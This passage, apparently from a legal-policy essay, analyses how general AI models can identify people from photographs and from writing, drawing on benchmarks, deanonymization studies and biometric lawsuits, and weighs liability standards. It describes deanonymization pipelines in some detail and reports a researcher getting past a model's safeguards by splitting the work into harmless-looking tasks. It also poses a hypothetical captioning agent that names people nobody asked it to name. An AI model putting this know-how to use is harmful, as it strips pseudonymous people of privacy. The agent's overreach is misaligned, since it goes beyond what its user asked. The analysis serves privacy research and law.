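Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, tested 41 general models without further training, using only the part of each model that turns an image into an embedding. One test used 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs from the web. OpenCLIP-H, an open version of CLIP, matched 96.77 percent of the same-person pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1 percent of the different-person pairs.

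| Model | Training task | LFW | Different poses | About 30 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H | Matching images with captions | 96.77% | 35.67% | 20.83% |
| BLIP-2 (OPT 6.7B version) | Connecting images with text | 96.27% | 43.33% | 16.40% |
| CLIP-L (336-pixel version) | Matching images with captions | 91.73% | 33.67% | 21.03% |
| DINOv2-Large | Learning from images without captions | 31.30% | 5.10% | 1.40% |
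| SAM-Huge | Outlining objects | 4.93% | 1.87% | 1.10% |

These are true match rates at a false match rate of 1 percent. The pose test uses the same people as LFW but pairs pictures taken from more widely differing angles. OpenCLIP-H missed almost two thirds of the genuine matches on that test.

The models also rely on more than the face. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) repeated the LFW test with a stricter limit of 0.01 percent false matches. OpenCLIP-H matched 81.73 percent of same-person pairs when the pictures included hair, shoulders and background, but 64.97 percent when they were cropped tightly around the face. AdaFace, a specialized face recognition model, did better on the tight crops, matching 99.09 percent of pairs compared with 77.31 percent on the wider pictures. A general model might therefore match two pictures taken at the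 same race more easily than a picture from the race and a passport photograph.

### Why CLIP matches faces and SAM does not

Captions on the web often name the people in a picture. To match the caption "Jodie Foster at a film festival" with the right photograph, a model has to tell her apart from other women, so training on captions rewards it for learning features that distinguish people. SAM (the Segment Anything Model) learned to trace the boundaries between objects, which it can do without telling one face from another.

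Sony and colleagues likewise credit training with language for the strong results, but ALIGN, which Google trained on more than a billion captioned images, matched only 50.67 percent of the LFW pairs. The models also differ in design, size and data, and the benchmark did not vary these one at a time.

Blurring might also explain SAM's low score. The benchmark describes SAM's training images as "privacy-respecting" but does not say whether the model was trained on blurred faces. If it was, the low score would be weaker evidence that a harmless training task prevents recognition, because the blurring might have prevented it instead. Training the same model once on blurred faces and once on clear ones would separate the two explanations.

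SAM's embeddings also contain more information about identity than the benchmark score suggests. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) fitted a linear formula that translates SAM's embeddings into those of InternVL3, a model that handles images and text, and tested it on celebrities whose pictures they had not used for the fitting. After translation, a same-person pair scored higher than a different-person pair about 83 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent before, so a low score from one method does not prove that a model holds no information about who is in a picture. The translated embeddings would still make a poor search tool, because they matched only 13 percent of same-person pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1 percent of different-person pairs.

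### Had the models already learned these faces?

Many people in LFW are public figures, and developers train models like CLIP on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. The models may have learned these people's faces, or even the same photographs. If so, the scores would be weak evidence about the runner.

CLIP recognizes famous faces much better than obscure ones. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, gave CLIP portraits of celebrities and a list of 500 names, and it ranked the right name first 88.7 percent of the time. In a similar test on LFW, CLIP correctly named 87.1 percent of the pictures of people with more than 50 photographs in the dataset, but only 16.0 percent for people with just one. It would probably do even worse with the runner, since even the people with one photograph in LFW had usually been in the news.

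A model can match two pictures of a person without a name, however, and the iris results suggest that it can also match pictures of people it did not learn to recognize in training. Sony and colleagues tested the same general models on near-infrared close-ups of eyes from 224 people, collected by the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2, reached a true match rate of 97.55 percent at a false match rate of 1 percent. The benchmark does not describe who the 224 people were. Even if some were well known, ordinary portraits on the web are unlikely to have taught a model what their irises look like in infrared light. Texas law lists iris scans as biometric identifiers, so the ability to match irises is legally relevant in itself.

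That figure may overstate how well DINO recognizes people. DINO scored only 42.10 percent on a University of Notre Dame collection with 293 people. SAM could hardly match faces but scored up to 82 percent on the Delhi images, which suggests that the Delhi test is easy. Pictures of the same eye may also be easier to match because they share lighting or eyelid position, although cropping the pictures to the iris lowered DINO's score only slightly, to 96.66 percent.

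The celebrity objection therefore weakens the face results, but it does not explain away the general ability. Testing the models on faces of private people whose photographs had never been online would settle much of the question. Until someone does that, the LFW scores are best treated as an optimistic estimate of how well these models would match two pictures of the runner.

### From two pictures to one person in a crowd

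A false match rate of 1 percent sounds low, but it applies to every comparison. Someone who wants to name a stranger usually compares one photograph with many others, and the expected number of false matches is the rate multiplied by the number of other people searched:

| People searched | False matches at 1% | At 0.01% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | About 100 | About 1 | 0.1 |
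| 1,000,000 | About 10,000 | About 100 | About 10 |

Suppose the runner belongs to a club with 100 members, and someone searches the members' portraits with OpenCLIP-H. If the model performed as it did on LFW, the search would on average return her and one other person. A search of 10,000 race entrants would probably return her too, but with about 100 others, so a match picked at random would have about a 1 percent chance of being her. If the pictures showed her from different angles, the search would miss her about two times in three. These figures are averages, and the false matches would probably include many women who look like her.

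The searcher can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but a general model then misses many genuine ones. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* tested this on 50,000 people, in five groups of 10,000. At a false match rate of 0.01 percent, OpenCLIP-H matched 32.58 percent of same-person pairs and BLIP-2 matched 50.21 percent, while AdaFace, a specialized system, matched 99.29 percent. In a US government test on difficult border-kiosk images, the best specialized system missed 3.38 percent of genuine matches at a false match rate of 0.001 percent, a limit ten times stricter.

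In a real search, many people would also be missing from the searcher's list of names. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* tested this with a list that covered only half of the celebrities, so CLIP had to reject the rest. With the threshold set to wrongly accept 1 percent of the unlisted faces, CLIP correctly named 55.5 percent of the pictures of listed people.

So a general model is poor at finding one unknown person in a city, but it can be good enough to check a suspicion. A man who thinks an anonymous dating profile shows his former partner needs only one comparison. Someone who knows a stranger's running club and approximate age has reduced 10,000 candidates to a few dozen, and can check the matches by eye.

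The Texas condition concerns the purpose of "uniquely identifying a specific individual", whether or not the attempt succeeds. Someone who searches 10,000 faces for the runner has that purpose even if the search returns 100 wrong people. If a stranger's use counts, a developer could lose the exemption over a task that its model does badly. A law that tested capability instead would have to specify the group size and error rate that count as identification, because the same embeddings might single out one person in a club but not in a city.

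### Asking a chatbot to compare faces

Multimodal models, which answer written questions about pictures, let people compare faces without handling embeddings. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave open-weight models pairs of pictures and asked whether they showed the same person. Half the pairs did, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best general model, Qwen2-VL-7B from Alibaba, averaged 81.10 percent across six tests. One specialized system averaged 97.31 percent, and a second, trained on synthetic faces, reached 92.81 percent. The researchers did not test commercial models because of the datasets' license terms.

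Several models did no better than chance, including LLaVA 1.5, which scored exactly 50 percent on every test. Yet its image encoder, a version of CLIP, matched 91.73 percent of the LFW pairs in the 41-model benchmark. An examiner who only asked the chatbot questions would conclude that it cannot compare faces, but anyone with the weights could compare them using the encoder's embeddings. A capability test would have to specify which method the examiner should use.

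*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026), a newer study, had nine open-weight models rate from 0 to 100 how likely two pictures were to show the same person, instead of answering yes or no. The researchers measured each model's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pairs are equally common. On IJB-C, a dataset with many pictures and video frames of each person, the best general model had an equal error rate of 8.54 percent. On RFW, a dataset with far fewer pictures per comparison, its rate was 34.39 percent. The researchers attribute the gap to averaging, since a mistake about one pair of pictures matters less among dozens of pairs. A person with many photographs online may therefore be easier to recognize than the runner, even if the model was trained on neither of them.

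This method is also slow. A chatbot has to examine each pair of pictures separately, whereas software that uses embeddings processes each picture once and then compares only the resulting numbers. The roughly 10,000 comparisons in the IJB-C test took an average of 20 days of computing per model on one high-end chip, partly because each comparison involved many pictures.

Multimodal models can also be much worse than CLIP at naming people. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photographs of each, but failed on all four of the footballer Lionel Messi, twice calling him Cristiano Ronaldo. Because it gave wrong names rather than declining, the failures look more like a lack of ability than a refusal.

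### Refusing to name people

Developers can train a model not to answer questions that would identify someone. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such training hides what a model can do. It tests models on 40 fictional people created for the study, so no model could have learned about them in training. Each person has ten images and a written profile. The tasks include deciding whether different images belong to the same person and connecting a face to a place and then to an identity.

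The researchers counted a refusal as a failure, and also calculated accuracy on the questions that each model answered:

| Model | Refused | Correct, counting refusals as failures | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 87% | 88% |

GPT-5's overall score makes it look much less capable than Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, but GPT-5 was slightly more accurate on the questions it answered. The questions it refused may have been harder, which could explain part of that advantage. The images also include clues such as names, fingerprints and documents, so the results reflect an ability to connect evidence about a person, not just face recognition.

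GPT-5 refused about 30 percent of the tasks when set to reason briefly and 68 percent when set to reason at length. At the medium reasoning setting, it refused 43 percent in English and 56 percent in Chinese. The four models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Some chatbots refuse to identify people, which protects the runner from their casual users. This safeguard doesn't work for a model such as CLIP, because it returns numbers for any input instead of answering requests.

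### Closing the gap with specialized systems

Someone who wants better results can fine-tune a general model on faces. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) notes that researchers have adapted CLIP and DINOv2 to identify faces using LoRA, a light method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to the survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), fine-tuning can improve general models significantly when there is little training data, but their advantage shrinks when developers have large face datasets. A general model is therefore most useful as a starting point for someone with few pictures.

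The results also depend on what the extra training teaches. FaceLLM is a version of InternVL3 fine-tuned to understand faces in general. In the test by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, it averaged 73.99 percent, barely more than the original model's 72.10 percent. Miao and colleagues needed only a few photographs per person to make LLaVA name the members of a small group. Teaching a model to pick out a few particular people seems much easier than teaching it to recognize anyone.

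A face search company could also improve its product by combining its face recognition model with one that somebody else built to describe pictures. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* reports that adding BLIP-2's similarity scores to AdaFace's raised the true match rate on one difficult dataset from 72.64 to 83.31 percent, at one false match per million comparisons. With ArcFace instead of AdaFace, the gain was only about one percentage point.

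General models can also help identify people from face embeddings that a company already holds. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab and colleagues fitted a linear formula that converts embeddings from specialized models into CLIP embeddings, which takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. Without access to the pictures, CLIP then picked the right celebrity from 500 names for 63.0 percent of the embeddings from the best specialized model and 16.7 percent of those from ArcFace.

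The researchers also used an image generator to turn translated embeddings back into faces. The generated faces matched the original pictures on 76 to 83 percent of traits such as beard, glasses and age group, compared with about 60 percent for unrelated faces, but they were not close enough for recognition software to treat them as the same person. In *Zellmer*, the Ninth Circuit relied partly on evidence that nobody could reconstruct a face from Facebook's face signatures. Rubab and colleagues did not test those signatures, and fitting the formula requires running the face recognition model on a set of photographs. Still, a general model released for another purpose can change what someone can recover from biometric data collected years earlier.

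## Re-identifying people from text they wrote

Suppose the runner also posts on an injury forum under a made-up name. She mentions the harbor near her physiotherapist, the pupils who tire her out before evening training, and the marathon she ran in the year she turned thirty. Even if no developer has trained a model on these posts, someone can use a language model to infer from them that she is probably a teacher in a particular coastal town, and may then find her name in the results of local races.

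Robin Staab and three colleagues described this risk in *Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models* (2023). They found that models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from people's writing with high accuracy, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). The personal information comes from text the user supplies, so a model could reveal it without having memorized information about anyone.

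### Guessing facts about a writer

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a program that automates this kind of attribute inference. It uses four language model agents to plan the search, collect a user's posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. It produced an average of 86 details on each of 250 very active Reddit users, fewer than 5 percent of whom had disclosed an explicit identifier. In an example the researchers made up to resemble the real posts, a man gives away his height by worrying about whether he would fit into a small sports car.

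The researchers did not know the truth about these users, so they could only judge whether a sample of the details was correct. They did know the correct answers for a second dataset of comments by 300 invented people. Using GPT-4, AutoProfiler got their occupations right 95.4 percent of the time, their locations 88.1 percent and their incomes 75.6 percent. GPT-4 could not have been recalling facts about real people, so the result is good evidence that it inferred these details. The result may not fully apply to real users, whose comments differ from the invented ones.

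A profile of someone's personal details does not necessarily reveal their name. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users whose details seemed most identifying and entered those details into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates for each user, and only one for a user whose location, occupation, education and gender they had inferred. They did not contact that user to confirm the match.

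### Precision and recall

A program that matches accounts to people can name the wrong person, or fail to name anyone. Suppose the injury forum has 100 pseudonymous members, all of whom are on a list of local runners. The program offers names for 50 of them and declines to guess for the rest. If 45 of the names are right, then:

- precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 45 ÷ 50 = 90 percent;
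- recall, the share of all the members it names correctly, is 45 ÷ 100 = 45 percent.

If the program answers only when it is more confident, it might offer 20 names and get 19 right. Precision rises to 95 percent, but recall falls to 19 percent. Researchers therefore fix the precision and compare recall.

### Matching accounts on a large scale

Lermen and colleagues built a program that matches accounts in four stages:

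1. **Extract.** A language model summarizes what each account's posts reveal about the writer.
2. **Search.** Software turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the candidates most similar to the target.
3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the candidates on this shortlist and selects one, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The program ranks its matches by confidence and reports only those above a chosen threshold.

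To measure precision and recall, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. One of their two sources was Hacker News, a technology forum where some users link to their LinkedIn profiles in their public biographies. The researchers collected 987 such profiles, had a language model remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000.

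For the other two datasets, they split each Reddit user's history in half and tried to match the halves. One dataset separates 9,781 users' posts in the main film community from their posts in five smaller ones, and reduces both sets to film reviews. The other separates users' earlier comments from their later ones, with a year's gap between them, and places 5,000 of these users among 10,000 candidates.

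| Test | Recall at 99% precision, older method | Recall at 99% precision, language models |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film communities | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit, a year apart | Close to 0% | About a third |

The older method is based on a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It needs structured data such as lists of ratings, while language models can work from ordinary prose. Lermen and colleagues report recall of up to 68 percent at 90 percent precision.

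The film test gave much lower results because its data contained much less information. For nearly half of its users, the two halves had only one film in common. For users with ten or more in common, recall at 99 percent precision rose to 17.0 percent. Taste in films can therefore identify someone who writes enough about films, but people reveal far more when they discuss their work.

The 45.1 percent figure is uncertain because it corresponds to about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones, and a few extra errors would move the threshold considerably. In the same paper's analysis of how the number of candidates affects the results, recall at this precision was 33.0 percent with the same 89,000 candidates.

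### From test accounts to people who are hiding

People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide, so their posts are less cautious than those of someone who feared exposure, even with the link deleted. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason, but argue that the program should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary accounts than about the linked ones.

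Even if that is so, precision could fall. With 445 right answers and four wrong ones it is 99 percent, but with 45 right and four wrong it is 92 percent. Many real accounts also have no match in the attacker's list, whereas every account in the main tests had one. The researchers give a formula for this:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match in the list. Of those accounts, the program names a share *T* correctly and a share *M* wrongly. *F* is the share of accounts without a match that it names anyway. Suppose *T* is 50 percent, *M* is 2 percent and *F* is 1 percent. If every account has a match, precision is 0.50 ÷ 0.52, or 96 percent. If only one account in 100 has a match, precision drops to 33 percent, so about two thirds of the names the program gives are wrong.

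An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. This estimate is fragile because it holds only if the program names the wrong person for no more than about one in a million accounts without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts. If the true rate of wrong names were one in 10,000, precision would be about 8 percent.

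### Linking and naming authors

Someone can also link two anonymous texts by the same person without learning who wrote them. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, did this with 147,367 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Software first selected the 2,000 reviews most similar to a given one. A language model then compared these in groups of ten, keeping the closest matches for further rounds until at most 20 remained. The test had only 25 cases, supplied by nine reviewers who recognized their own work. The top five included another review by the same person in seven cases (28 percent), and the top 20 did in eleven (44 percent), whereas random guessing would almost never have succeeded.

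Recent models can sometimes name an author from a single text. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the 125-word opening of an unpublished column, and it named her. It also identified her from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, as she describes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. It failed to identify friends of hers who publish little, although for one of them it guessed two other members of the same chat group.

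In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically. One of them had been a program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2020 and still had 15,136 reviews from it. Neither the reviews nor the names of their 3,342 authors had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2, without web access or a list of candidates, named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, did so for 5 percent.

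Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and for 69 percent of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It gave a confidence score with each answer, and answers with a score of at least 25 percent were right 87 percent of the time. Someone trying to identify commenters could therefore ignore the low-confidence answers and rely on the rest.

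A text's subject can help identify its author, although these results are often described as recognition by style. A commenter on *claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested Opus 4.7 on eight of his own texts. It recognized four, and he thought it had connected them to him by topic. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI model reword a text protects its author only partly, because the content still contains clues. Nobody has yet shown how well these models can identify authors from style alone.

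### Memory, reasoning and search

A model that identifies who wrote a text may be using facts stored in its weights, reasoning from clues in the text, or searching the web. A rule about training data would affect these methods differently.

| Source of the ability | Clearest evidence | What a rule on training data could change |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the weights | Reviewers named from one text, without web access | A good deal, for people whose writing developers leave out |
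| Reasoning over clues | Traits inferred for people who do not exist | Very little, because the skill does not depend on any one person's data |
| Live web search | Hacker News users found by a program that searched the web | Nothing, because the pages stay online |

There is strong evidence that a model's ability to name a writer depends on facts in its weights. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92 percent of the stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but none of the 91 stories by authors it did not know. If developers left the runner's signed writing out of their training data, a model probably could not name her from a forum post alone. A rule requiring this would have to apply before training, since deleting her writing from the web does not remove it from existing models. The Texas law could not serve as that rule because its list of biometric identifiers does not include writing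 style.

The web search results come from a separate experiment by Lermen and colleagues. They gave a search program anonymized descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, and it correctly identified 67 percent of them, with 90 percent precision. Leaving those users out of the training data would not have removed the pages the program found.

Memory is harder to separate from reasoning in the matching tests. Lermen and colleagues suspect that developers train most models on Reddit and Hacker News, though not on LinkedIn profiles. They note that recall rose when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that memory cannot explain everything. But longer reasoning also helps a model retrieve memorized information. Desai and colleagues found that it raised Fable 5.2's success rate from 8 to 38 percent for Reddit users who were slightly familiar to the model, and hardly changed the rate for those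 who were very familiar. The results for invented people are better evidence that reasoning is enough to infer someone's traits.

### "Investigators could always do this"

A defender of the training exemptions could reply that a patient detective could always have found the runner from her posts. Lermen and colleagues largely agree, since a skilled investigator would notice the same clues their program uses. The difference, as Staab and colleagues had already argued, is the cost. The web search program cost between $1 and $4 per person. AutoProfiler needed about 30 seconds and 59 cents to profile a Twitter user, which Du and colleagues estimate would take a person an hour.

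At those rates, someone could investigate every account on a forum with 10,000 accounts for at most $40,000. Profiling them by hand would take one person about five years of full-time work. Most pseudonymous people were safe because nobody would spend that much effort on them, and they lose this protection when the effort becomes trivial. The defender's reply is more convincing in the case of a stalker with a single target, who might have spent a week on the search anyway.

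The cost of re-identifying people also matters legally, because European regulators consider it when they decide whether data is anonymous. An unchanged collection of forum posts could therefore become personal data when a better model comes out.

Models may also be better than people at some kinds of re-identification. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave 20 researchers and Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, the titles and abstracts of papers and five possible authors for each. The model ranked the right author first 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the researchers. Random guessing would have scored 20 percent, so something about the test probably misled the researchers and exaggerated the model's advantage.

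### Promises that bind only the holder

Rules on de-identified data, such as California's, rely partly on the holder's promise not to re-identify anyone. In 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. The researcher Tianshi Li matched descriptions of the scientists' projects to published papers and identified 6 of the 24 people she tried. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 and believe they identified 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, although they could only check the matches by hand.

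None of these researchers needed Anthropic's help, because anyone could download the transcripts. Even if Anthropic had promised never to identify the scientists and kept that promise, they would still have been exposed. The runner published her posts herself, so there was no data holder to make such a promise.

The language model's developer cannot reliably prevent this either. Li got around a model's safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues' program also consists of steps, such as summarizing and ranking, that people often request for ordinary reasons. Desai and colleagues report that models rarely refuse to name an author.

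In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the research, Lermen considers limits on bulk access to user data the most effective short-term measure that platforms can take. But such limits come too late for much of what people have already written, because anyone can download archives of old comments. His team used these archives for the test with comments a year apart, so it did not need access to Reddit.

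## Whose intent counts, and how it could be proved

Identifying a stranger with a general model often involves more than one company or person. Suppose a developer trains an image model on captioned photographs from the web, so that people can search their own picture collections by description, and publishes the weights. A second firm uses the weights in an app for race organizers and adds a gallery of 10,000 named portraits of entrants, so that runners can upload a selfie and get their pictures from the race. A man then uploads a photograph he took of a stranger on a train. She is one of the entrants, and the app returns her name.

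### Three parties to one identification

The developer captured by far the most faces but had no interest in whose they were. Under the GDPR's biometric rule, a court would judge the developer by its own purpose. In Texas, its position depends on whether someone else's use can end the training exemption, which the statute leaves open.

The firm captured the portraits and turned each one into an embedding only to help people find pictures of themselves. The app does this by working out which entrant a face belongs to, so a court would probably find that the firm had the purpose of identifying people. The firm could still argue that it never meant to identify this runner in particular.

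The man on the train had the clearest purpose of all, but he may not have broken Texas's biometric law, because its consent duty applies only to capture for a commercial purpose and he was merely curious. If he had downloaded the weights himself and made his own gallery from a running club's website, there would be no firm to sue either, and the developer would be the only company involved.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and foreseeability

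A legislature that finds this result too lenient can choose a less demanding standard than purpose. The table shows how four common standards apply to the case, assuming the law covers all three parties.

| Standard | What someone must prove | Developer | Firm | Man on the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual purpose | The party wanted to identify someone, or wanted others to | Not liable | Probably liable | Liable |
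| Knowledge | The party knew, or was practically certain, that an identification would follow | Unclear | Liable, since the app identifies people every day | Liable |
| Recklessness | The party knew of a serious, unjustified risk and went ahead | Liable if it had seen evidence of the risk and had no good reason to go ahead | Liable if it knew that users could upload anyone's picture and added no check | Liable |
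| Reasonable foreseeability | A reasonable party would have expected the risk and taken more care | Liable if it left out reasonable precautions | Probably liable | Liable |

Knowledge is difficult to apply to the developer. Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite a rule from a standard summary of American tort law. Someone who knows that a result is "substantially certain" to follow, and acts anyway, counts as having desired it. Suppose a million people download the weights, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using them to name a stranger. The expected number of such users is 10, and the chance that there are none is:

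(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

The developer can be practically certain that somebody will identify a stranger, but not that anybody will identify the runner. Courts usually hesitate to treat such statistical certainty as intent. For example, a construction company that puts up enough buildings knows that some worker will get hurt, but it does not intend the injury.

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which gives a developer a reason not to look for it. A developer that tests its model on pairs of faces, finds that the model matches most of them and publishes it anyway has created evidence against itself, while one that never runs the test can say it didn't know. A foreseeability standard removes this advantage because it depends on what a careful developer would have found out. Researchers have already published tests in which general models matched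 faces well, so the maker of a similar model could hardly claim that the ability was unforeseeable.

### When nobody wanted the identification

Sometimes no human has the purpose that a law requires. Suppose a club secretary asks an AI agent to write captions for an album of race photographs. Without being asked, the agent compares the faces with portraits on the web and adds names. The secretary only wanted captions, and Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions the way people do. They warn that the use of such programs might escape liability if liability depended on intention.

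They propose two remedies that courts already use for corporations and for people whose intentions can't be observed directly. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or the law can ignore intentions and require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

They argue for treating programs more strictly than people because subjective standards exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats was at least reckless, meaning that he knowingly ignored a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of making a mistake. This concern doesn't apply to a program, which has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

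Ayres and Balkin apply this mainly to defamation and copyright, and divide the duties among the company that trains a model, the company that fine-tunes it, the company that offers it to the public, and the user. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter its outputs and plan for foreseeable misuse. In the runner's case, the developer would have to consider that people might use its model to match faces, and the firm would have to consider that users might upload pictures of strangers. The man would be responsible for his own search under the ordinary rules for people.

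The argument is convincing for the captioning agent, where a purpose test might find nobody responsible, but it is less complete for published weights. Fear of a lawsuit can't deter a program, but it might lead a university laboratory to withhold a useful model. The general duty of care that Ayres and Balkin cite also concerns physical harm, so a legislature would probably have to state that it extends to revealing someone's name. The output filters they recommend do little once someone runs the weights on their own computer.

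In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional. They rely partly on experiments in which agents kept pursuing a goal and formed their own strategies. Under their approach, the captioning agent's search might count as deliberate without the law treating the agent as a person. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape a negligence claim just because the exact path to the harm was new. If the developer could expect its model to expose people, it would not matter that nobody had predicted a captioning agent.

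### Photographs that found new purposes

IBM clearly stated the purpose of its Diversity in Faces dataset, which was to help others check how diverse their own datasets were. Yahoo, which then owned the photo site Flickr, had released about 100 million of its users' photographs in 2014. Face recognition worked less well for women and people with darker skin, so IBM researchers took a million of the pictures and measured features such as facial distances, symmetry and skin color. Anyone who requested the data had to complete a questionnaire and accept terms that allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited identifying the people pictured, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Microsoft's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022).

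In February 2019 a Microsoft contractor completed the questionnaire and received the dataset. He was designing a test for face recognition software that Microsoft was thinking of acquiring, which sounds like a commercial use. An intern at Microsoft Research also obtained the dataset, for a study of how people judge whether two faces look alike. Both looked at some of the photographs and found them unsuitable.

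Two Illinois men whose pictures were in the dataset sued Microsoft under the state's biometric law. In October 2022 Judge James Robart ruled for the company because the relevant events had not taken place mainly in Illinois. He also found no evidence that Microsoft had used the men's biometric data to its benefit. He did not need to decide whether the contractor had broken IBM's terms or whether anyone had meant to identify people.

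Establishing what two people, a contractor and an intern, had done with one dataset took more than two years of litigation, with sworn statements, depositions and emails. Microsoft never confirmed where the contractor had stored his copy. The intern's purpose was easier to prove because she had emailed her supervisor to explain why the pictures were no use to her.

The men also sued other companies. Amazon won on similar grounds, and the cases against IBM and the face recognition company FaceFirst ended by agreement, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Google won in March 2024, but the men amended their complaint. That December, a judge rejected their claim that Google had illegally profited from the data but let them pursue the claim that it had collected the data without consent, as Bloomberg Law's *Flickr Users Advance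 Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database* (2024) reported. Google settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

Unlike IBM, the two University of Washington professors and their students who built MegaFace in 2015 always meant their dataset for face recognition. They built it from the same Flickr collection, and it contains more than four million photographs of some 672,000 people, according to the New York Times' *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*. The university required researchers to agree to terms of use before downloading it. Google, Amazon, Tencent, SenseTime and others used MegaFace to test or train their systems, according to Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns*, and companies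 that had downloaded it said they had not known what they were getting into.

The people who supplied, built and used MegaFace had different purposes. The Flickr users wanted to share family pictures, the professors wanted to measure how well software recognizes faces, and the companies wanted better products. The university stopped distributing the dataset in 2020, but that did not remove the copies that others already had.

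Photobucket, an old photo-hosting site, announced a new purpose for its archive before acting on it. Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed* describes a complaint alleging that in 2024 the company's chief executive spoke publicly about licensing its more than 13 billion images to train image generators and build face recognition databases. The company then emailed people who had not used their accounts for years. Under its new terms, anyone who did not opt out within 45 days agreed to the use of their biometric data. The law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* that even users who clicked the link to delete their account had to go through those terms first.

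Under the Texas training exemption, a customer could probably train an image generator on the archive without consent, but could not rely on the exemption to run a service that names people from the same pictures.

Four people sued Photobucket in Colorado in December 2024. Photobucket (2025) replied that any future harm was speculative and that it had not collected or used biometric identifiers. The plaintiffs dispute this. Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data* reports that the company told at least one Illinois user that it might already have sold his data.

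On March 10, 2026, Judge Philip Brimmer held that the plaintiffs could seek court orders but not damages. He also held that leaving pictures in a dormant account does not count as continuing to use the site, so two of the plaintiffs had not accepted the new terms. A third had, and most of her case went to arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) confirms that he paused the rest of the lawsuit until the arbitration ends. Although the company's purpose was public from the start, the plaintiffs still have to prove what it did, and no court has yet decided whether the plan was lawful.

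### Deleting the data and deleting the model

If a company breaks a data rule, a regulator can order it to delete the photographs, the face templates made from them, or the model it trained on them. Deleting one does not delete the others.

| Case | Photographs or other records | Face templates | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, US order, 2021 | Delete those of users who had closed their accounts | Delete those made without express consent | Delete |
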